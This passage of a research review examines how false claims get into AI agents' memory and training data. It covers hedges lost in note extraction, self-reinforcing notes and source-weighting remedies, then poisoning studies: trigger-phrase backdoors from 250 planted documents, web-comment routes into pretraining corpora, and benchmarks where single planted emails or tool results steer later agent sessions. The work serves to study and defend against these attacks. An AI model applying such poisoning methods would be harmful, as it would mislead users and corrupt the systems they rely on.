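*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) follows a single claim from a chat message to a decision. A user mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, is now an admin, when she is really a viewer, the lowest of four access levels. A memory system stores the remark, and in a later session an agent reads the note to decide which of Alice's requests to grant.

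Two of the systems, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract standalone facts from conversations. Kwon gave each of them the remark in five wordings, and both recorded all five as flat statements such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third store, which kept every message word for word, produced no such statements.

The products removed the sign that a user had made the claim. Kwon describes this as rewriting a hedged remark into a confident fact, but none of the five remarks contained a hedge. They were casual, and one began "Just confirming". The scoring tested for attribution by checking whether the note contained a word such as "said", "noted" or "user". The verbatim store puts "user" in front of every message, so it was almost certain to pass.

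Better evidence about how doubt gets lost comes from a test of Zep, a memory service that keeps facts in a graph and reconciles new ones with old. When a message said that someone was "probably" an admin, Zep never stored this as a definite fact in 12 cases. When the message began "rumor has it", Zep recorded the promotion as fact in 11 of 12. It also dropped the attribution from all 12 claims that had one. Zep kept the original messages too, so the store still contained the doubt that these records left out.

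Instructions can reduce this loss. When Kwon told the extracting model to preserve hedges and attributions, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and notes of confident statements were still usable. A LangMem prompt in the benchmark *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) already includes an instruction to add caveats to uncertain or reported information.

Notes can also lose subtler information. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, compared pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the models writing the notes turned "is working" into "works", which removes the hint that the job may be temporary. They never made the opposite change. In later decisions, one model acted without asking the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes,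 but several others showed no difference.

Even when a hedge survives in the text, a search may not distinguish the hedged claim from an assertion. Kwon compared the vector for "Alice's clearance is admin" with the vectors for several other sentences. A version with "probably" had a cosine similarity of 0.91, a denial 0.78 and an unrelated sentence 0.52. The denial would pass RecMem's similarity threshold of 0.7. This supports the suspicion that RecMem counts denials of a claim as recurrences of it, although RecMem compares whole exchanges and its embedding model may behave differently.

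Once an agent has written a note, later rounds of consolidation may not check it again. The consolidation prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) tells the model to carry stored knowledge forward because it has already passed a test of worth and "is not judged again", though a later statement may revise it. This rule makes sense because repeated rewriting can degrade notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that kept condensing their experience into a text memory could improve briefly and then get worse, sometimes performing below the same agents without memory. Leaving notes alone preserves their details, but it also preserves any mistake in the first version until somebody contradicts it.

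### What a later session acts on

To find out which features of a note matter, Kwon put the false claim about Alice directly into the prompt and changed only its wording. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
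| Credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because it reflects the mix of requests. When a confidently worded note falsely described Alice as only a viewer, the three models tested refused requests they should have granted, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

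Confident wording mattered far more than the named source. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer claims from government agencies to claims from social media users, but their prompts contained two competing claims, whereas Kwon's agent had only one note about Alice.

Some expressions of doubt had little effect. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" the same as a flat statement. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did not discuss the word in any of the 19 grants that Kwon examined. Claude Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of 19 but still granted the request. A later agent may therefore not take a speaker's doubt seriously even if the speaker's exact words are preserved.

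Adding a label was also unreliable. Labeling the note with an explanation that nobody had verified it cut Claude Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but those of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen stayed at 77%. When the note was correct, the label led Claude Haiku to pass 74% of requests to a human unnecessarily. Kwon argues that doubt works when it is written into the claim itself but not when it is attached as a label. But "recorded but never verified" is close to a label itself, and it stopped nearly all wrong grants, so the distinction is hard to apply.

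A stronger instruction, not to trust the note at all, stopped the wrong grants but made every model refer every request to a human, even when the note was right. A second source restored correct decisions. When Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, they made no wrong grants and referred no requests. The directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative, so this doesn't show that the models could recognise a second source that was wrong. For the backup claim, the equivalent would be to read the server's configuration before acting on the notes.

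A note can also be true when written and later become outdated. In another test, Alice had been an admin but lost the role. If the same session mentioned the change, both products updated their records and the agent made no wrong grants. If the change happened elsewhere, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A memory system can't record a correction it never receives, but it can record when it learned each fact. In one example, LangMem stored that the promotion happened "last week", which will seem equally recent whenever an agent reads it.

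Kwon built all these scenarios by hand, and some are very small. The test of outdated notes used four sessions per condition, with four requests each. The percentages describe these scenarios and do not estimate how often working systems fail. The contrast between flat and hedged wording is better supported, since it also appeared at a higher temperature and, more weakly, in a task about approving expenses.

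### When a user builds up a claim

Kwon's users made their claim once, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, varied how a user delivered a claim. They measured separately whether the agent saved the claim and whether the claim affected later answers. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

In one task, a user tells the agent over five turns that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The researchers then clear the conversation and open a new one, in which the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients. The earlier claim can reach the new conversation only through notes the agent chose to write. Another language model scores the answers on four measures of how far they rely on the claim, and the failure rate is the average of the four.

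| | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent saved the claim, across all deliveries | 46.7–49.2% | 28.2–34.3% |
| Later failures when the user stated the claim in full at the start | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| Later failures when the user built it up or spread it over several turns | up to 53.3% | up to 47.9% |

Spreading a claim over several turns hardly changed how often the agents saved it, but slightly raised the later failure rate. Because the second conversation starts afresh, the way the claim was delivered can affect it only through the saved notes. Runs with a saved claim failed 68.1% of the time and runs without one 35.6%, a gap of 32.5 points. Even if the whole 2.5-point range in Hermes-Agent's save rates favoured the spread-out claims, the extra notes would add only about 0.8 points to the failure rate (2.5% of 32.5), but the observed rise was 3.8 points. Unless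 the rest is due to chance, it must come from what the notes said, perhaps because a claim built up gradually leaves a fuller or firmer note.

Mao and colleagues call this an effect of repetition, but their users added to a claim or revealed it in pieces rather than repeating the same sentence. The agents also decided for themselves what to save. The researchers waited only 20 seconds before examining OpenClaw's files, so its nightly promotion job presumably never ran. A system with a recurrence threshold is designed so that repetition affects what gets saved.

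The form of a claim had much more effect on whether the agents saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a written note, but only 23% of those presented as a passing opinion. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims phrased as a procedure and 7% of opinions. In 38.8% of all runs, the agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by saving an opinion as a fixed preference or a fact.

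The gap between saved and unsaved claims overstates the effect of the notes, since a model that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to agree with it again. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the gap only to 28.4 points. An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives more direct evidence. Strongly instructing it not to save lowered its save rate in Hermes-Agent from 22.8% to 14.2% and its failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. Asking the agent to correct the stored note also worked better than retracting the claim in conversation.

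### Summarising as a second look

Writing a note can also give a model a chance to reconsider. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models on MANBENCH, a set of 4,838 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone. It then read messages from a group of other agents who all favoured the same wrong answer, and answered again. In a further condition, the model wrote a summary of its memory and reasoning, then answered in a new conversation that contained only the summary. Xu and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that the group overturned:

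share lost = (questions right alone but wrong afterwards) / (questions right alone)

The results below are for groups whose members had no assigned roles.

| Model | Share lost straight after the discussion | Share lost after writing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |

Consolidation entrenched the error in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share lost fell in all 12 other models. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to memory decay, which seems unlikely because nothing in the procedure makes a memory fade. A simpler explanation is that the immediate test allowed only an answer, while the summary step asked the model to write out its reasoning.

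One of their examples fits this explanation. Asked how many tails humans have, the group argues for three because embryos have tail-like structures. In its summary, the model dismisses this as speculation and concludes that the answer is none. The summary is therefore a new judgment on the question and not just a record of the discussion. GPT-5 got 13.6% of questions wrong after summarising, compared with 17.6% alone. Since it also lost a few correct answers, it must have corrected more than a third of its original mistakes.

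The groups supplied arguments as well as repetition, so the cause of the errors is hard to isolate. Each agent wrote 50 to 80 words to make the wrong answer seem reasonable. In the example about tails, the agents mostly reword one argument, but no condition tested what happened when they stated the answer without arguing for it. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost about 37% of their correct answers to a single agent and about 56% to a group of seven, after which the effect levelled off. The first agent caused most of the loss, much as the first exposure has the largest effect on people.

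GPT-4o's immediate losses fell from 46.0% to 17.8% when it was asked to settle on its own answer before considering the group's. Training can make a model too resistant to the group. A Llama model trained only to resist misleading groups lost 38.5% of its correct answers when the group was right. Adding examples of helpful groups to the training reduced this to 1.1%.

### How an agent becomes its own witness

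In these experiments, a claim goes through the memory only once. An agent in regular use keeps reading its notes and writing new ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this with two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The agent π chooses an action aₜ, such as a reply, based on the current input xₜ, the notes that a search R retrieves from the memory Mₜ, and its goals gₜ. An update rule U then produces the next state of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, its result oₜ and any reward rₜ. Because the action depends on the old notes and feeds into the new ones, a stored claim can return to the memory looking like new information.

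Suppose three notes contain the claim, copied from a handover file, that the server deletes its backups on Fridays, while two agents have checked the folder and reported that it doesn't. An engineer asks about the backups. The system follows the majority of its notes, three to two, so it tells her the backups are deleted and saves that answer as another note. The next time someone asks, the majority is four to two. After ten questions it is thirteen to two, although nobody has checked the server again. Each saved answer is a blind copy, so it should not have changed the odds that the claim is true.

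Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, use the term memory correlation bias for the underlying fault, in which a system treats notes from one source as independent evidence and the copies form a false majority. They argue that the error reinforces itself when the system writes its conclusion back into shared memory. They did not run this loop over time, which leaves the size of the effect in practice to be measured by the trials that compare promotion rules.

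The loop can also satisfy a recurrence threshold. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for agent memory, raises its confidence in a fact when the agent recalls and uses it, and promotes facts that appear in three or more sessions. If such a system also extracts facts from the agent's own replies, one remark by a user and two replies based on it, each in a different session, would be enough to promote a fact. Removing recalled text before searching transcripts, as OpenClaw does, would prevent this as long as the system can recognise what the agent recalled.

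Deleting the original note may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that influences what an agent does and one that the agent also writes into a new note. In the second case, the new note stays in the store unless somebody finds and removes it too.

An agent can create new observations that appear to support its belief, which *Belief Memory* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error. Suppose an agent believes the note about Friday's deletions and moves the backups to another disk every Thursday. On Saturday a second agent finds the folder empty and records another deletion. The second agent really did observe an empty folder, so a test that checks only for copied notes would miss the error. Detecting it would require a record that the first agent had emptied the folder.

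The proposed remedy, BeliefMem, keeps rival explanations in the store with a probability for each. This gives the agent a reason to try the alternatives, but the rule for updating the probabilities still needs independent evidence. BeliefMem uses a rule called noisy-OR. In its standard form, n observations that each support an explanation with strength q give it a probability of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a strength of 0.3, one observation gives 0.30 and five give 0.83. Five restatements of the same note would also give 0.83 if the system counted each one as an observation.

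### Weighing sources instead of notes

Lin and colleagues propose a remedy called Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA), which estimates how many separate pieces of evidence lie behind the notes a search returns. A trained network divides each note among up to six slots, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. If the system has recorded the notes' lineage, CAMA uses it to steer related notes toward the same slot without forcing them into it.

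Let zᵢⱼ be the share of note i that belongs to slot j. The presence eⱼ of a slot is the largest share that any single note gives it, and pⱼ is that presence as a fraction of the total:

eⱼ = maxᵢ zᵢⱼ  and  pⱼ = eⱼ / Σ e

With the setting that Lin and colleagues use, the effective number of sources is

effective number = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

If the network assigns each of five paraphrases of one web page 90% to one slot and 10% to another, the effective number is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. Fifty paraphrases would give the same number. If an agent then checks the server, and the network assigns the resulting note 20% to the first slot and 80% to the second, the number rises to about 2.0.

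CAMA chooses between conflicting answers by averaging the support for each answer within a slot, so that extra copies add no weight, and by giving more weight to slots that seem reliable. If the evidence seems insufficient, it can search again with a different query or trace a note back to the earlier note it came from, up to three times in total.

The researchers tested CAMA on three memory benchmarks, adding paraphrases and summaries of existing notes as well as some new independent evidence. The table shows results for one of them, MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. MADAM-RAG, the strongest competing method, has several agents debate conflicting passages.

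| Method | Right answer found when copies of a wrong one outnumber it | Answers that changed when copies were added | Overall accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 38.7% | 41.2% | 51.3% | 3,200 |
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 44.8% | 51.8% | 12,800 |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 63.4% | 28,900 |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 67.3% | 14,600 |

Copies swayed CAMA much less than they swayed a majority vote. CAMA used about as many tokens as the vote, but more than four times as many as plain retrieval. Most of the benefit came from grouping the notes by evidence. Without that step, CAMA found the right answer in only 48.2% of the cases where it was outnumbered. Without the guidance from recorded lineage, it still found the right answer in 63.4%, which suggests that the network can recognise many copies from their content.

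The copies in this test were probably easier to recognise than many in real use. Lin and colleagues made them by paraphrasing and summarising known notes, and recorded the source of each. If the same faulty monitoring script misled five agents, they would write about different Fridays, with no note derived from another, and the network would have to infer the shared cause. CAMA also operates when an agent reads its notes and leaves the redundant ones in the store, so a recurrence threshold that counts them could still promote the claim.

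## Attack experiments and chatbot audits: what coordinated repetition achieves

If a system keeps whatever recurs, anyone can make it keep a falsehood by supplying the repetitions. This is a form of poisoning, the planting of false or harmful material in training data or memory so that a system learns or stores it. In theory, a recurrence threshold only determines how many repetitions an attacker must supply. Attack experiments measure how many planted items it takes to change a system in practice, and audits of public chatbots look for the effects of a real campaign.

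### Planted documents and the size of the corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a bigger training corpus, which dilutes whatever an attacker adds, gave little protection against one kind of attack. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in its prompt.

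At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers poisoned the later training of a finished chatbot, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

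These experiments planted a trigger behaviour, not a belief, and there is reason to expect beliefs to respond differently. Suppose 1,000 pages in a corpus correctly describe a backup program's default setting, and an attacker adds 250 that make a false claim about it, so that the claim appears on 20% of the pages about the setting. If the corpus grows tenfold and the accurate pages grow with it, that share falls to about 2%. But if nobody else uses a trigger phrase, the planted documents are the only ones that show what follows it, however large the corpus is.

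Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Churina and colleagues' finding that few answers changed when only a tenth of the statements about familiar facts were false. If the explanation is right, a claim nobody else writes about, such as one about a single company's server, may be almost as easy to plant as a trigger.

The researchers stopped before the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so it is unknown whether the gibberish trigger would survive it. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

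### Planting a claim

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) comes closer to showing false belief. The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. According to a summary by the hospital system NYU Langone, this significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

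One token in 100,000 is a tiny share of a general corpus, but so is the text about any one drug or vaccine. Planted text on that scale could therefore be a large part of the training text on that subject, so the figure doesn't show that a few false pages can outweigh many accurate ones.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents per fact. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500. Slocum and colleagues produced much stronger beliefs with thousands of documents, but in a larger model and with different tests.

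An attacker also has to get the text into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a comment under a web page would end up in pretraining data. The study used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments instead of posting any on real sites.

| Step | Share that passes |
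|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page survives the developers' filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. The true number may be higher, because they detected comment sections without checking whether each site blocks automated posts, and they tested only one set of filters.

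Deduplication did not help, presumably because the filter tested compares whole documents, and the same comment under two different articles leaves two different documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted text that read less naturally, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

The researchers then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured the effect by comparing the probability of a sentence that favoured the chosen company with the probability of the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how often the models preferred the attacker's version before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to answer requests.

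| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before | 65 million parameters, after | 1.3 billion parameters, before | 1.3 billion parameters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Repetition had a clear effect on the larger base model, but the effect levelled off. Ten times as much planted text raised the preference from 63.7% to 71.2%, and another tenfold increase added almost nothing. Even at the lowest rate, about 520,000 of the 52 billion tokens the model trained on were planted. These came from only 40 short texts per pair of companies, so each text probably recurred a couple of hundred times.

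Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, although none of its examples dealt with the planted preference. The larger model kept only 2 to 3 points of the shift. This is encouraging, but even the larger model is tiny by commercial standards. The clean models also had almost no preference between the companies, which made the claims easier to plant.

### Ways into an agent's memory

An agent's memory is an easier target for attackers than a training corpus because it is much smaller and the agent itself fills it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which outside text can become a lasting note. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing rule to save whatever seems useful. It may also summarise a long session when its context fills up or the session ends. Finally, it may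 turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in which an agent encounters planted text, for example in a document or an email, during an ordinary task. The researchers check whether the agent stored the text. If it did, they start a new session and check whether the stored text affects what the agent does. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The later-influence columns include only cases where the agent had stored the text.

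| What the planted text does | Stored by OpenClaw | Later influence, OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes | Later influence, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Gives an order that depends on the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a message before the agent summarises | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
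| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a step to a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The attack in the third row repeats the same message across the agent's inputs, either word for word or in paraphrase. The summarising model treats the repetition as a sign of importance, without being given a threshold for doing so. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that the attack both gets stored and affects a later session, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 60% for Hermes. For a plausible false fact, the figures are 0.5% and 27%.

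Repetition may therefore help an attacker most when the agent is cautious about what it saves, as OpenClaw was. But the two attacks also differ in wording and channel. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers would have had to plant the same message once in some sessions and five times in others.

On average, Hermes stored 66.7% of the planted messages and OpenClaw stored 34.3%. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's broader rule about what to save and its lower threshold for summarising. Hermes also loads its notes into every new session, whereas the tested version of OpenClaw looked them up only when the agent chose to search. These habits should make an agent better at long tasks, but the benchmark did not measure how much usefulness OpenClaw lost without them. The tests predate the August 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose release notes list a check on where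 each memory came from.

### How often one item is enough

Many attacks on memory need no repetition. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to agents with five different memory designs. In one scenario, an email falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed. A single message entered the agent's memory about 98% of the time, and the agents later acted on the planted content in about 60% of tests.

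Torres and colleagues also argue that simple deduplication would defeat an earlier attack, which depended on an agent storing the same text hundreds of times. They base this on the attack's design and did not test it, but it is plausible. However, deduplication does not stop a single convincing email, and it may miss paraphrases like those in MPBench.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed single planted items for longer. They gave an agent a series of ordinary tasks, such as handling email or bank transfers. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and used one of five memory systems. The attacker's only action was to add a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session.

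| Memory system | Runs in which the item entered memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs in which this happened at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

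A single planted item was enough to affect between about one in seven runs and nearly half, depending on the memory system. When another model refined the item's text by trial and error, the range rose to 30–71%. An attacker can therefore affect more runs by improving the wording of one item instead of adding copies.

Storage alone was a poor predictor of harm. Graphiti stored the item nearly every time, but it searches for short facts about how things are related, and these sometimes omitted the planted instruction even though the store still held the full text. Mem0 stored the item less often, possibly because it condenses each session into facts and leaves out the rest.

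After an agent followed a planted instruction, the record of that session sometimes entered memory as a new note containing the same instruction. In the runs with unrefined text, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these later notes, depending on the system. The benchmark, like OpenClaw, leaves retrieved notes out of the text it passes to memory, but the instruction still spread because the agent's own actions and replies remained in the record. An attacker facing a recurrence threshold of three might therefore have to supply only the first appearance, although Yang and colleagues did not test such a threshold.

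Loading about 50 harmless conversations into memory first gave some protection. Every system then retrieved the planted item less often and followed it in fewer later tasks. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on the item. In the other four systems, the item still influenced 13% to 45% of runs. Ordinary notes compete with the planted one for space in the prompt, much as accurate pages compete with a false claim in a training corpus.

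Most of these attacks planted instructions, which an agent can obey without believing anything false. The results apply best to claims that lead directly to an action, like the false email address. A false note about Friday's backups would do harm only when a task depended on it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material, offers a test outside the laboratory. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network writes nothing of its own and collects its material from sources including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It therefore repeats existing claims a huge number of times under many site names but adds no independent observations.

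NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether chatbots repeat the network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. They also wrote that the 3.6 million articles the network published "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but the audit could not show how many of those articles had reached a model.

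Academic researchers soon disputed the finding. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots supported false claims in only 5% of answers. The details of NewsGuard's test in the table come from an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
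| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign way | 13 prompts: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 5 on other obscure claims, 3 on widely debunked ones |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Outcomes | Repeated the claim 33.6%, debunked it 48.2%, gave no answer 18.2% | Supported the claim 5%, did not support it 95% |

The choice of claims explains little of the gap. Each prompt in the second study produced 32 answers, so the ten prompts on obscure claims produced 320. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood were among those 320, the rate would be only 6.6%.

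Different definitions don't explain it either. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation, although NewsGuard reported debunked claims separately. The researchers' own strict definition excluded about ten chatbot answers that presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Another auditor might count these as spreading the claim, but adding them would raise the researchers' rate only to about 7.5%.

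The style of the prompts could matter more. A third of the answers NewsGuard collected, 150 of them, came from malign prompts, which it wrote to imitate people who want to spread disinformation. The chatbots repeated a false claim in about 151 answers in total, so nearly all the failures could have come from malign prompts, or they could have been spread evenly across the three styles. This is hard to check because, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and some of the others may have done worse.

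Both samples are smaller than they look. In the second study, each chatbot answered each prompt eight times, and three of the four rarely changed their answer. The 416 answers are therefore correlated and provide little more evidence than one answer for each of the 52 combinations of chatbot and prompt. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so neither the 33% nor the 5% figure applies to the chatbots of late 2026.

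### Training, search and missing pages

The network's claims could reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned them in training, where millions of copies might make a difference. Or the chatbot may find a Pravda page when it searches the web, and one page that ranks well is enough for that. Both are more likely when no reliable page covers the subject, which researchers call a data void.

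Most of the evidence from the audits points to chatbots searching the web for topics that few other pages cover. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited Pravda sites. All 34 were about obscure claims, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited these sites. Almost all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. ChatGPT rarely if ever cited the sites, although it ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft had adopted for Copilot in 2024. This suggests that the citations depended on how each product searches, not on what the model had learned.

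DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. It found that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites, so a chatbot that reads such an article, in training or through search, may pick up the network's claims indirectly and present them with Wikipedia as the source. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a similar process in which a story saturates fringe sites and AI systems then pick it up when they summarise what is online.

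About two-thirds of the answers that cited the Pravda network warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and only four answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood therefore did not rely on a Pravda page to do so. Other websites, training or plain error could explain those answers.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids as a rival explanation to "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence chatbots. If grooming worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda in response to many kinds of prompts. But flooding should also have the most effect on subjects with little other coverage. The table shows the share of pages on a subject that contain a false claim, for three levels of accurate coverage.

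| Accurate pages on the subject | One false page | 150 copies of the false page |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If a model's answers roughly follow these shares, 150 copies barely matter on a well-covered subject and are unnecessary on one that nobody else covers. They make the most difference between these extremes, where deduplication would also help most. Finding Pravda citations only for obscure claims is therefore compatible with both explanations, but it counts against the stronger idea that volume alone can overcome good coverage. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same stories.

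An audit of public chatbots can't isolate the effect of training, because the chatbots search while they answer and their developers rarely publish the training data. Turning search off would help, but a false answer still wouldn't show where the model learned the claim. Pravda copies other outlets, so the model may have learned it from the original article. Auditors would need an otherwise identical model trained without Pravda's pages, and outsiders can't get one for a commercial chatbot.

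Tian and Rizoiu had such a control in their study of the Australian bushfires, where police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. They asked each model for the number and checked whether its answer was below 50 and whether it was below 100. Models trained on the false Facebook posts were wrong in 86 of 96 checks, but models trained on unrelated text were also wrong in 68. Without this control, an auditor might have blamed the posts for all 86 errors.

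## Comparative trials of rules for admitting claims to memory

A fair comparison of promotion rules has to measure the false claims each rule lets in, the true claims it keeps out and the work it leaves to people. Measuring only one kind of error isn't enough, because a rule can avoid letting in false claims by promoting nothing, or avoid losing true ones by promoting everything. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure all three for a range of rules, but they calculate false promotion differently. If a rule promotes 100 true claims and all ten of the false claims it sees, its false promotion rate is 9% as a share of the claims it promoted, but 100% as a share of the false claims.

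### Counting sources and asking people

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested GovMem, a rule for deciding which claims from agents' work records should enter long-term memory. GovMem gathers observations that make a similar claim and groups those that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier note, so they don't count as independent evidence. It then looks for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim holds as widely as its wording suggests. Finally, it admits the claim to memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

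The researchers first generated artificial candidate claims, including copied, outdated and deliberately planted ones. In all their tests, false promotion is the share of promoted claims that the rule should not have promoted.

| Rule | False promotion | Good claims promoted | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count occurrences | 59.7% | 100% | none |
| Count distinct sources | 62.5% | 50% | none |
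| GovMem with verification | 4.0% | 96% | 15.1% |

Counting sources did slightly worse than counting occurrences. For every 100 good claims, counting occurrences promoted all 100 along with about 148 bad ones. Counting sources promoted 50 good claims and about 83 bad ones, which cut the good claims by half but the bad ones by only 44%. Some good claims had been copied, which probably made them fail a test of distinct sources. GovMem had an advantage in this comparison because the artificial data contained the kind of dependency information it was designed to use.

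The next test used 120 candidates from the researchers' own project records and reports. Human annotators judged 67 of them safe to promote.

| Rule | Promoted | Unsafe claims among these | False promotion | Safe claims promoted, out of 67 | Sent to review |
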